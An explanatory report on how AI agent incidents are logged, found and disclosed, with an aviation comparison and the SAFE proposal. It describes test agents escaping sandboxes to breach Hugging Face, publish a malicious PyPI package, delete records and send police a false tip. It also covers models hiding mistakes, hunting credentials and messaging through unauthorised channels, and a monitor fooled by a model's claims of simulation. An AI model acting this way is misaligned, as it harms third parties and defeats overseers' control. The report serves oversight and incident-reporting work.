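Anyone who may need an explanation later should copy the transcript and the damaged folder before trying to undo anything, because restoring the files removes the evidence of how the agent left them.

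### How a user reports damage

The built-in way to report damage in both Claude Code and Codex is the general `/feedback` command. In Claude Code, the command sends Anthropic the full conversation history, including code, and can open an issue in a public repository. Anthropic keeps these transcripts for five years, so running the command soon after an incident is a simple way to preserve the evidence for longer than 30 days, if the user is willing to share the whole session.

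Many users don't have that choice. Administrators can disable the command, and it is off by default when Claude Code runs through Amazon Bedrock or the equivalent services from Google and Microsoft. Reports that do get sent arrive alongside feature requests and complaints about ordinary bugs. Unless the developer sorts them carefully, a report of a deleted home folder can wait in the same queue as minor requests.

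### Keeping the log with the user or with the developer

In Event A, the home user's local transcript contains the most detail, and the user can read it without asking anyone. But the user may lose it along with their other files, and the developer won't learn of the accident unless the user reports it. A copy kept by the developer would survive a wiped disk and could show that hundreds of other users had the same accident. But it would contain only what the harness sent to the model, and it would be stored with many other people's secrets, where a single break-in could expose them all.

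A company in the position of the one in Event B doesn't have to choose between the two. It can send the event feed to storage that its agents can't write to, turn on command recording, and limit access to a few investigators. It would then have its own account of the deletion to compare with the hosting provider's. But it has to set this up before an incident, and a small firm that has just started using agents may not know that the default feed omits the commands.

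In Event C, neither kind of log helps the volunteer much. The transcript is on a stranger's computer, the administrator's export belongs to the stranger's employer, and `/feedback` works only from inside a session. The volunteer can ask the employer for its records, or ask the model developer to preserve the session before it expires, but first they have to find out that an agent was involved and which one. If that takes two months, the developer's standard copy will be gone.

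## How have AI developers found and disclosed unintended actions?

Developers usually keep full traces of their own tests, so they can investigate these tests far more thoroughly than incidents on customers' computers. The most detailed accounts of agents exceeding their instructions therefore come from testing and internal use. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published several such accounts between July and October 2026.

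### Hugging Face: the victim published first

In July 2026, OpenAI was internally testing its models' hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models got around the controls that kept them off the internet. They then broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, and gained access to a limited amount of private data.

Hugging Face told the public about the incident before OpenAI did, according to Willison's (2026) timeline. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had breached some of its systems and said it did not know which model the agent ran on. On 21 July, OpenAI said that the agent was its own and that the two companies were already working together on the clean-up. Hugging Face published a longer account on 27 July. OpenAI dates the incident to 7–13 July, so the public learned whose agent it was eight days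 after the activity ended.

For those first days, Hugging Face, like the volunteer in Event C, could tell that an agent had been in its systems, but not whose agent it was. The Record reports that when its investigators asked leading AI models to help analyse the attack, the models' safety filters blocked the work, and the investigators had to use an open-weight model on their own machines. A filter can't easily distinguish a victim studying an attack from someone planning one, so the victim had less help available than the attacker.

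OpenAI's first account was also incomplete. It later acknowledged that the agent had breached several other companies' services, The Record adds.

### Anthropic searches 141,006 test runs

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company began its review on Thursday 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By Friday it had identified three incidents. On Monday 27 July it notified the three affected organisations and Irregular, the partner that had built the tests, and it published its report on 30 July.

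All three incidents occurred in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompts told Claude it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access, and the models gained unauthorised access to real systems. One model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the hour or so before PyPI's security software removed it.

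Anthropic published quickly, six days after discovering the incidents, but the earliest dated from April, so it had held the evidence for about three months without noticing it. The two organisations it had reached had not noticed anything either, and it was still trying to contact the third. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had generally run automated reviews after its evaluations had finished, on only a sample of the transcripts.

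Anthropic did not name the affected organisations, and it withheld most of the transcripts to protect them. It has since released the transcript of the PyPI attack.

### AISI reports its own test

On 4 August, AISI reported another case from testing, involving Claude Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was then its standard practice for cyber tests but no longer is. In nine of 43 runs, the model exceeded the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

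AISI's rate of nine runs in 43 is far higher than the six in 141,006 that Anthropic had found. Anthropic counted many different tests, including runs in which the model may never have reached the internet, so the difference in rates doesn't mean that AISI's tests were thousands of times more dangerous.

In this case, an outside tester held the records and published first. Anthropic released its own analysis 80 days later, on 23 October, alongside a further report from the institute.

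### A fourth incident, and 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's July search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have internet access. In a reassessment published on 9 September, Anthropic said it had used an AI agent for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly.

Staff found this set in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January 2026. Staff had therefore found a gap before METR examined any of the material.

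Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many as in July. They included many tests unrelated to hacking, as well as training runs and the logs of subagents. The search had two stages:

1. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 1.9% of the total.
2. Claude reviewed those 9.2 million transcripts for unauthorised actions.

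The search found the four known incidents and no others as severe. That is reassuring, but finding the known ones is a fairly easy test, since Anthropic knew what they looked like when it designed the search.

The first stage also determines what kind of harm the search can find. It is suited to detecting whether a model reached a real system that should have been out of bounds. If an agent emptied the wrong folder on its own machine, the transcript might contain no internet address, and Claude would never have reviewed that transcript.

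### Why Anthropic withdrew its first explanation

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure." According to Anthropic, the models attacked real systems because they mistook those systems for part of the exercise. The main evidence was the models' reasoning text, which regularly described the internet as simulated.

Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September, conceding that it had been too confident about the models' beliefs when its only evidence was what the models had said.

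By then it had run experiments as well as read the transcripts. In the most important experiments, researchers restarted a model partway through the incident, edited the evidence it saw, and observed whether its actions changed. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but attacked about as readily. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If the model had attacked because it sincerely but mistakenly believed the systems were simulated, weakening the grounds for that belief should have made more difference.

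The researchers also showed individual tool results from the incident to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the rest of the run. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a biased way that justified continuing, and had been reckless. Tests of the model's internal activity found only weak evidence that its statements differed from its internal state.

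The experiments also cast doubt on another conclusion from July. Anthropic had taken some encouragement from an internal research model that stopped once it identified its target as real. When researchers re-ran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped by luck the first time. The experiments partly supported the hope that newer models behave better. In a simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, versus roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

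The September account says that Claude Opus 4.7 also deleted records belonging to one of the companies, which the July report did not mention.

Anthropic blames its early mistakes partly on the wish to disclose quickly. Careful experiments take weeks, but the affected organisations could replace stolen passwords without knowing why the model had attacked them, so Anthropic was right to notify them on 27 July. It could also have published the same facts on 30 July and left the cause open, which would have taken no longer. The early count and explanation were both wrong, but only the count required a bigger search to correct.

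### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed a set of milder cases, which *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups into four kinds. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its web tool.

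The best-known case began on 18 July, when Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, the model filled in the tip form and falsely indicated that it might have information. Anthropic had told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), those instructions did not forbid submitting forms.

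Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them on Wednesday 7 October. They then found it in the website's records. A spam filter had caught it, so it was never forwarded to investigators and the harm was prevented. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", though 81 days had passed between the tip and the notice.

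Anthropic briefed the White House on the cases involving US government bodies and notified each agency. It did not name the organisations and limited the detail it gave about each case, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The Philadelphia police chose to speak publicly. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

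The dates in the main cases, all from 2026, show where the time went:

| Case, all from testing | Event | Found | Those affected informed | Developer's publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion (OpenAI) | 7–13 July | By 16 July, by Hugging Face | Hugging Face found it independently | 21 July |
| First three Claude incidents | From April | 24 July | 27 July, one not yet reached | 30 July |
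| Fourth Claude incident | January | August or early September | By 9 September | 9 September |
| False police tip | 18 July | By 7 October | 7 October | 9 October |

In the first three Claude incidents, Anthropic took months to find the problem and less than a week to tell people. A disclosure deadline that started only when the developer discovered an incident would have made little difference to the affected organisations.

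### What METR was allowed to see

Outside investigators can correct a developer's account, but they depend on the developer for access. After the Hugging Face intrusion, two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe agents coordinating a hack over several days through an unauthorised shared message board. They state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

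Greenblatt (2026) points out that OpenAI had also decided which days counted as part of the incident. The investigation could therefore have missed earlier warning signs or later repeats outside those days.

Anthropic agreed to broader terms for METR's investigation of the four Claude incidents. METR can examine transcripts from outside the incident period, and employees may share confidential information with it. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

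METR's other recent work on Anthropic covers different questions, but it shows how much the terms of an outside review can vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) relied entirely on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but redacted nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers.

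METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. Readers can't check the redacted evidence, but they can give the conclusions less weight. If outside reviewers lacked that right, their reviews could appear much better supported than they are.

In August, METR (2026), which also tests agents, reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers in charge.

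### What developers have promised

OpenAI promised a reporting standard after new press reports about its agents misbehaving on the public internet, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports, several of them about incidents during training. Models had concealed mistakes, looked for credentials they were not authorised to use, uploaded files to public websites, or exchanged messages between training runs that should have been separate.

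Under the framework, any employee can flag a suspected case to the safety and alignment teams. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe three tracks:

- OpenAI publishes cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days.
- It publishes cases that need a minor investigation within 12 business days.
- Cases that need a larger investigation take longer. These will generally be complex ones that involve third parties.

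OpenAI may issue an early notice before an investigation ends, though security and legal obligations can delay the details. Employees who think an incident should be public can appeal to senior leadership if colleagues overrule them. This appeal is a useful protection, but senior leaders also have the most reason to worry about the company's reputation.

The people who most need an explanation are on the slowest track. The framework sets no fixed deadline for complicated third-party cases, so the volunteer in Event C could wait indefinitely. Some delay in publishing is justified, because disclosing a security flaw before the victim has fixed it invites more attacks, but a developer can still tell the victim privately.

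The deadlines also don't limit how long a case can go unnoticed. OpenAI described its six reports as covering behaviour observed in the last six months, while Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October 2025. If both are right, OpenAI took around five months to notice that incident.

Finally, the framework covers only misalignment, so it leaves out many ordinary accidents. It might not cover a loss like Dana's if OpenAI attributed the loss to a bug in the harness.

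Anthropic has promised a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. Its October report was part of an effort to publish such accounts more often, in addition to the system cards that accompany each new model and the risk reports it publishes every three to six months.

These promises are voluntary and don't bind Google or any other developer. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the industry has no common framework with explicit disclosure standards. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, so a company that publishes few reports may have had many incidents.

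### What carries over to customers' machines

Anthropic could search for incidents from January because it still had the transcripts in August. It normally keeps copies of customers' Claude Code sessions for only 30 days, if it has copies at all, so it would usually have had no transcripts to search for a customer incident that old.

Even with the transcripts, unintended actions would be harder to find in customers' use than in the misconfigured tests. No model was supposed to reach the internet in those tests, so any sign of a real website was suspicious. Customers' agents routinely visit websites and delete files because people ask them to, so neither action is much of a warning sign.

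Users' reactions can show which actions were unwanted, sometimes without anyone filing a report. OpenAI uses AI models to search past ChatGPT conversations for places where the user's mood worsened, then look for something ChatGPT did that could have caused it. It does this only where users' settings allow the company to use their data to improve its models. A similar search of coding sessions might find a user who asks where their files went, but it would miss users who seek help elsewhere without mentioning the loss in the session, or who haven't noticed it yet.

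The developer would probably have to search on request for an outsider such as the volunteer in Event C. The volunteer could supply the time of the change and the account name, and the developer could look for a matching session. This would be much easier than scanning hundreds of millions of transcripts, but it would work only if the developer had kept the right one.

### Detecting a failure while the agent is working

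Real-time monitoring reduces the need to find old transcripts, and it can sometimes prevent damage. After the July incidents, Anthropic built a classifier for its test environments that looks for attempts to probe or escape them and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks a suspicious action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

Anthropic also tested whether other monitors would have caught the three incidents it disclosed in July. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which customers already use, would have blocked two of them. A separate monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the run would have missed the PyPI attack, because it accepted the statements in Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's first explanation in July had relied on the same kind of statement. Monitors therefore need to judge an agent's actions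 independently of its justifications for them.

OpenAI offers monitoring for agents that customers build on its models. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions for signs that it has misinterpreted instructions in risky situations, including destructive changes. Depending on how a customer's software connects to the model, the system can either stop the conversation or only send an alert. It does not cover OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface.

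The review runs alongside the agent's work, so an action may finish before the monitor flags it, and stopping the conversation doesn't undo it. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so an alert ten seconds later would have been too late to save the disk, though it could have stopped the agent from doing more damage and shown Crane immediately where to look.

Blocking an action avoids that delay, but the monitor still has to detect the danger. A monitor given only the text of Dana's request and the agent's command would have had little evidence that the action was dangerous.

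An OpenAI alert also contains little evidence. The first message gives only an identifier, which the customer uses to retrieve the alert. The alert may describe a general category of concern, but it may omit the reason, including for customers with zero retention. OpenAI tells customers to preserve tool calls and their own application records, and warns that its alerts are not a complete audit history. A customer who hasn't kept those records may learn that an agent did something worrying but be unable to find out what it changed.

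## Why should developers disclose incidents, and what speaks against it?

Even a customer who keeps every log may not know whether an agent's mistake was a one-off. The developer may be able to find out by comparing cases from many customers, but publishing the answer could bring lawsuits and bad press. Other industries have dealt with this conflict for decades, and aviation has the best-known way of easing it.

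### What disclosure is good for

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington. The plane descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. According to a briefing by NASA (2021), a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same instruction six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. The United pilots told their company, but it had no way to share the warning with other airlines.

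Agents make this kind of repetition more likely because thousands of customers may run the same model version in the same harness, whereas two pilots differ in training and habits. One report of an accident like Dana's could warn all of those customers. It can also show other companies what to look for. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after OpenAI described the Hugging Face intrusion, which came from its internal testing, developers soon identified similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed.

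Users often cannot find the cause of an incident by themselves. In the GPT-5.6 deletions, only OpenAI had enough cases to spot the pattern.

Most of these benefits go to people other than the developer. Brundage and colleagues wrote in 2020, in a passage quoted by Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues, that the company that shares an incident takes the public-relations risk, while everyone who learns from it gains. Each developer would therefore prefer to stay quiet while its competitors publish. Sharing is much less controversial in principle than in practice. In a 2023 survey that Stein-Perlman and colleagues also quote, 96% of 51 respondents agreed at least somewhat that developers of advanced AI should report accidents and near misses to state bodies and to each other.

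Silence also damages public trust, because outsiders can't distinguish a company with few incidents from one that hides them. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes two slow disclosures. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. Companies in the United States have a lot of discretion over such decisions, since no broad law requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour publicly (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*).

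### Objections and replies

Companies have good reason to fear lawsuits. Crane contacted lawyers after the PocketOS deletion, and a frank account from Cursor or Anthropic might have helped those lawyers. Wei and Heim note in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that people and companies in many industries cite fear of liability as a top reason for not reporting. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if opposing lawyers couldn't obtain the reports. Some firms may keep fewer records to avoid creating evidence, which would undermine any investigation.

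Reynard's *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* (1992) points out that the vast majority of incidents in aviation lead to no liability. The same is probably true of an AI agent's near misses and of unwanted edits that take a minute to reverse. A wiped production database is different, and developers may need some legal protection before they will speak openly about incidents that serious. Reputation is a weaker reason for silence, because a company that stays quiet may still have to explain the incident if a journalist finds out about it.

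An account of an incident can help attackers, even when the incident was an accident and not caused by hidden instructions. Someone who read about Dana's case could publish a project in which the `cache` link leads to the user's home folder, then wait for people to ask their agents to clear the cache. A developer can reduce this risk by reporting the incident confidentially first and publishing the account after the fix. That should work for a harness, which the product maker can patch. Wei and Heim warn that safety problems in a model may be harder to fix, so a developer that waits for a complete fix may never publish.

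Users' private data is less of an obstacle, because others can learn most of what matters from an incident without it. To avoid Dana's accident, other users need to know the harness version, the permission rule and that the cache was a link, but not who was in the photographs. Removing names doesn't always hide a victim, though. Anyone who followed the news would recognise PocketOS in an anonymous report about a car-rental software company that lost its database in nine seconds.

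If the threshold for reporting is too low, complaints about minor edits could make serious cases hard to find. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which collects voluntary reports about US aviation, handles this problem by sorting its reports. Fewer than 20% of them enter its database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. A body that collected reports about agents could group them by version and cause. A thousand reports of Dana's accident would then become one entry with a count of the reports, and that count would also be useful.

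The objection with no complete answer is that disclosure hurts the companies that look hardest for incidents. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US State Department website (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of them. A developer that had never searched its logs would have had nothing to disclose and would have avoided the bad press.

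A legal duty to report doesn't solve this problem if it covers only incidents the company knows about, because the company can then avoid reporting by not looking. A duty to keep and search logs would help. Publishing the size of each search along with its results, as Anthropic has done, would also help keep readers from mistaking the results of a thorough search for evidence of a dangerous product.

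### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

After the TWA crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, wanted to hear about mistakes before they killed anyone. But pilots would hesitate to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which does aviation research but cannot punish pilots, to run the reporting system. It began operating in April 1976, funded mainly by the FAA, according to *ASRS*, NASA's account of the programme.

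The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out what happens to a report:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic, flight attendant or anyone else describes an unsafe event or condition on a form. A separate strip on the form identifies the reporter.
2. NASA screens the report. It forwards accounts of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and accounts of accidents to accident investigators and the FAA, with the names still attached.
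3. With any other report, NASA can use the strip to contact the reporter with questions. It then stamps the strip with the time and returns it as a receipt, without keeping a copy.
4. NASA deletes everything else that could identify the reporter or anyone named in the report.
5. It sends urgent warnings to the FAA and others who need them, and uses the reports for safety bulletins, studies and a searchable database.

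The analysts are retired controllers, retired mechanics, and active or retired pilots. NASA does not let them hold ongoing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

The reporter gets two protections. The FAA promises not to use the report, or anything derived from it, to punish anyone. It may still learn of the same violation from another source, such as radar, and rule that the pilot broke the rules. Even then, it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence, provided that the pilot:

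- broke the rule by accident
- did not commit a crime, have an accident or show a lack of competence
- has no other FAA violation in the previous five years
- reported to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it

The returned strip proves that the pilot reported in time. AOPA, a pilots' association, says pilots often file to get this protection, so the system doesn't depend on public spirit alone. The phrase "should have known" also gives pilots less reason to stay ignorant of their own mistakes, which would be useful in any rule for AI developers.

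### What a safe harbour should protect

The FAA's waiver is a safe harbour, a rule that protects people who report an incident from some of the legal consequences of reporting it. Some researchers want similar rules for AI. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers could pay a deposit when they join a voluntary scheme and get it back gradually if they participate in good faith. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) more cautiously recommends testing safe harbours in pilot schemes.

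A safe harbour could excuse the harm as well as protect the report. ASRS limits this risk by excluding accidents and deliberate violations. Its waiver also covers only the FAA's own penalties, so it is not a precedent for blocking private lawsuits. In Event B, a similar rule could keep a developer's confidential report out of court while leaving the company's customers free to sue over their lost data, using the hosting provider's log as evidence. Developers' lawyers might want broader protection, but the people who lost data would then bear the loss while everyone else benefited from what was learned.

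### Has ASRS made flying safer?

ASRS has earned pilots' trust. It has received more than two million reports, according to Wei and Heim, and the FAA says that NASA has never breached confidentiality. By about 2002, NASA had issued roughly 4,000 alerts on subjects such as confusing charts and problems with particular aircraft. The alerts show that the system finds hazards, but NASA gives no estimate of how many accidents it has prevented. An estimate would be hard to make because aircraft and training also improved over the same decades. NASA also warns that voluntary reports aren't a representative sample of events, so ASRS can't measure how often something goes wrong.

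Collecting reports isn't enough to prevent accidents. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found that ASRS and several other systems already held reports of close calls in the area. Homendy (2026) told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that pilots had filed 85 such reports in an airline-run programme between February 2020 and October 2024.

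Radar data showed many more close encounters. Between 2018 and 2025, helicopters on two routes near the airport came within 500 feet of airplanes 5.6 times a month on average, or about 67 times a year. The periods and definitions differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many close calls went unreported. The FAA had the radar data but had not used it to look for close encounters before the crash.

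Local controllers had proposed moving or removing the helicopter route after a near miss in 2013, but the FAA repeatedly failed to act. Helicopter operators mostly didn't know that their aircraft had been setting off collision warnings in airliners, and one changed its procedures when it found out. An AI developer could likewise collect complaints about deleted folders without searching its own logs, or notice a pattern and never tell the affected customers. People may then stop reporting, because voluntary reporting depends on the belief that someone will respond, as Pierobon (2026) argues in *Trusting the Process*.

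### Nine industries and seven design choices

Wei and Heim studied reporting systems in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe each system by seven design choices. The table uses these to contrast ASRS with state laws that require companies to report data breaches.

| Design choice | Options | ASRS | State data-breach laws |
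|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning or accountability | Learning | Mainly accountability |
| Who reports to whom | Users, victims, staff, companies, governments and others | Mostly aviation staff, to NASA | Companies, to state attorneys general |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety | Security |
| How far the risk has developed | From a hazard to a near miss to actual harm | Hazards and near misses, but not accidents | Breaches that have happened |
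| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Anonymous after processing | Known to the authority |
| What follows | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Alerts, studies and a searchable database | Possible regulatory action |

A reporting system's goal affects most of the other choices about its design. A system meant for learning needs people to admit mistakes, which they are less likely to do if whoever receives the report can fine them. Few systems try to serve both learning and accountability, and Wei and Heim suggest that a government that wants both may need separate systems.

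The evidence of results is stronger for breach laws than for ASRS. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari, which found that mandatory reporting to attorneys general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because it discouraged companies from taking risks. Kesari also found that in states that exempted breaches of encrypted data, companies did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. If a law on AI incidents covered only "misalignment", developers could similarly avoid reporting an awkward incident by classifying it as an ordinary software bug.

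Copying ASRS doesn't guarantee success. The US rail regulator set up a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railroads joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. The model seems to transfer more easily to another country than to another industry. NASA's *Cross Industry Applications of Reporting Model* reports that seven other countries had adopted it for aviation.

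### Voluntary, mandatory and mixed systems

Mandatory systems usually collect more reports of serious harm. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) compares two systems for New York hospitals. The state's mandatory system recorded 11,028 harmful events between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary system received 176 reports from the state over a similar period. This comparison exaggerates the mandate's effect, because the voluntary system was for events that caused death or severe or permanent harm, and the mandatory one appears to have covered a wider range. But this difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

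The road safety example is weaker. The US road safety regulator investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver-assistance systems between 2016 and 2021. After it made reporting mandatory, it recorded 522 crashes in less than two years. These figures are hard to compare because the first is for investigations and the second is for reports, and more cars had these systems by the later period.

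A mandate limited to serious harm would still miss most of the incidents developers could learn from. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Agents probably have many near misses too, such as deletions that a permission check blocked.

Dixon and Frase, writing for CSET, propose a mixed system. Organisations would have to report certain incidents, while staff and others could voluntarily report additional ones. Members of the public, journalists and watchdog groups would have their own channel. An independent agency would investigate the most significant cases. Every channel would collect a common minimum set of information so that the data is easier to combine. This is hard in US cybersecurity, which has at least 45 reporting requirements across 22 federal agencies, some of them duplicates.

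A mixed system would suit the three example events. The company in Event B might have to report the loss of its customers' database. An engineer who noticed a pattern of deletions like Dana's could report it voluntarily, and the volunteer in Event C could use the public channel. Different sources can also add detail to the same case. In aviation, air traffic staff supply 7% of the reports in the FAA's database of wildlife collisions and add information to another 7%, according to a study cited by Wei and Heim.

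Researchers disagree about whether reporting near misses should be mandatory. GovAI thinks it should be, while Shrishak, in a 2023 article quoted by Stein-Perlman and colleagues, argues that near-miss reports should be voluntary, confidential, easy to file and partly protected from fines. For agents, it is probably better to require reports of only the most serious near misses. A harness can record blocked commands automatically, so collecting them would be easy, but a regulator would gain little from millions of them.

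### Where the comparison with aviation fails

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) rests on the idea that the best way to learn why people did something is to ask them. A pilot can remember misreading a chart, but an agent's own explanation is weak evidence, so a system for agents would have to rely much more on traces. A developer that has kept the inputs and the model can also rerun the same situation hundreds of times, which is an advantage over aviation.

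The incentives also differ, because a pilot who reports a mistake protects their own licence and Dana has none to protect. The developer's staff who could explain the deletion don't know about it unless Dana complains, and their managers may not want to publicise it. A safe harbour for AI would therefore have to protect companies as well as individuals.

Anonymity is also harder to provide for developers than for pilots. NASA can remove a pilot's name and still warn everyone about a type of aircraft. If a developer reports a fault in its own model, the model's name identifies the developer, but without that name customers wouldn't know whether the warning applied to them.

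Wei and Heim add that AI developers compete in ways that discourage sharing, and that the industry has almost no labour unions, which help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes. If the AI industry copied aviation's close cooperation between companies and their regulator, that cooperation could also turn into undue influence.

Many agents have no single company that could report their incidents. When someone runs an open model on their own computer, the company that trained it may have no record of the session. Matias and Zhang report that developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents by early 2026, and they argue that open models and agents urgently need independent incident reporting.

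Pesticides may therefore be a closer comparison than aircraft because, like agents, they can harm both the people who use them and others far away. The United States gathers pesticide reports from many sources, including farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, hospitals and state governments. For agents, the sources would include users, hosting providers and maintainers of open-source software. They could report what an agent damaged, but explaining why it acted would require a trace that somebody else may hold.

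## Who should be told what, and how soon?

In August 2026, a group of technology companies proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a scheme for sharing such traces confidentially. It would also set deadlines for telling victims, other companies and the public about an agent's mistakes. SAFE mainly covers agents that get into other people's systems, so it would leave out many of the accidents that users complain about.

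### Who drafted SAFE

SAFE comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, which NVIDIA launched on 27 July to develop open security tools for AI. According to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), NVIDIA, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting. Hugging Face had a recent reason to take part, because OpenAI's agents had broken into its systems earlier in July.

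The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, published the draft on 4 August and asked for comments. Its *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes the purpose as shared learning rather than blame, and cites NASA's aviation reporting system as a precedent.

SAFE is still a proposal. When the Open Secure AI Alliance moved to the Linux Foundation on 2 September (THE Journal, *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation*, 2026), its website still listed SAFE as a draft open for comment (Open Secure AI Alliance, *AI security has to be built in the open*). The exchange does not appear to have started collecting reports since then.

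### What members would report

Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* lists three kinds of event that members would have to report:

- an AI system accesses or exploits a third party's system without authorisation
- it breaches confidential information
- it keeps probing a live system after the operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised

Members would also report certain near misses. Probing a live system can count as one even if the agent never gets in. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, since an agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news (quoted in Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). A workable threshold would have to leave out the routine commands that permission checks block every day. It should include a case where an agent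 found a working password for another company's server and tried to use it, but a monitor stopped the attempt.

"Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable," according to the draft that Axios quotes. A member would have to report a break-in even if the model thought its target was a simulation. This is sensible. Anthropic at first thought that its models had mistaken their targets for simulations in its test incidents, so under a rule based on intent it could have decided in good faith in July that it had nothing to report, even though the owners of the systems still had an intrusion to clean up.

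### What members would keep

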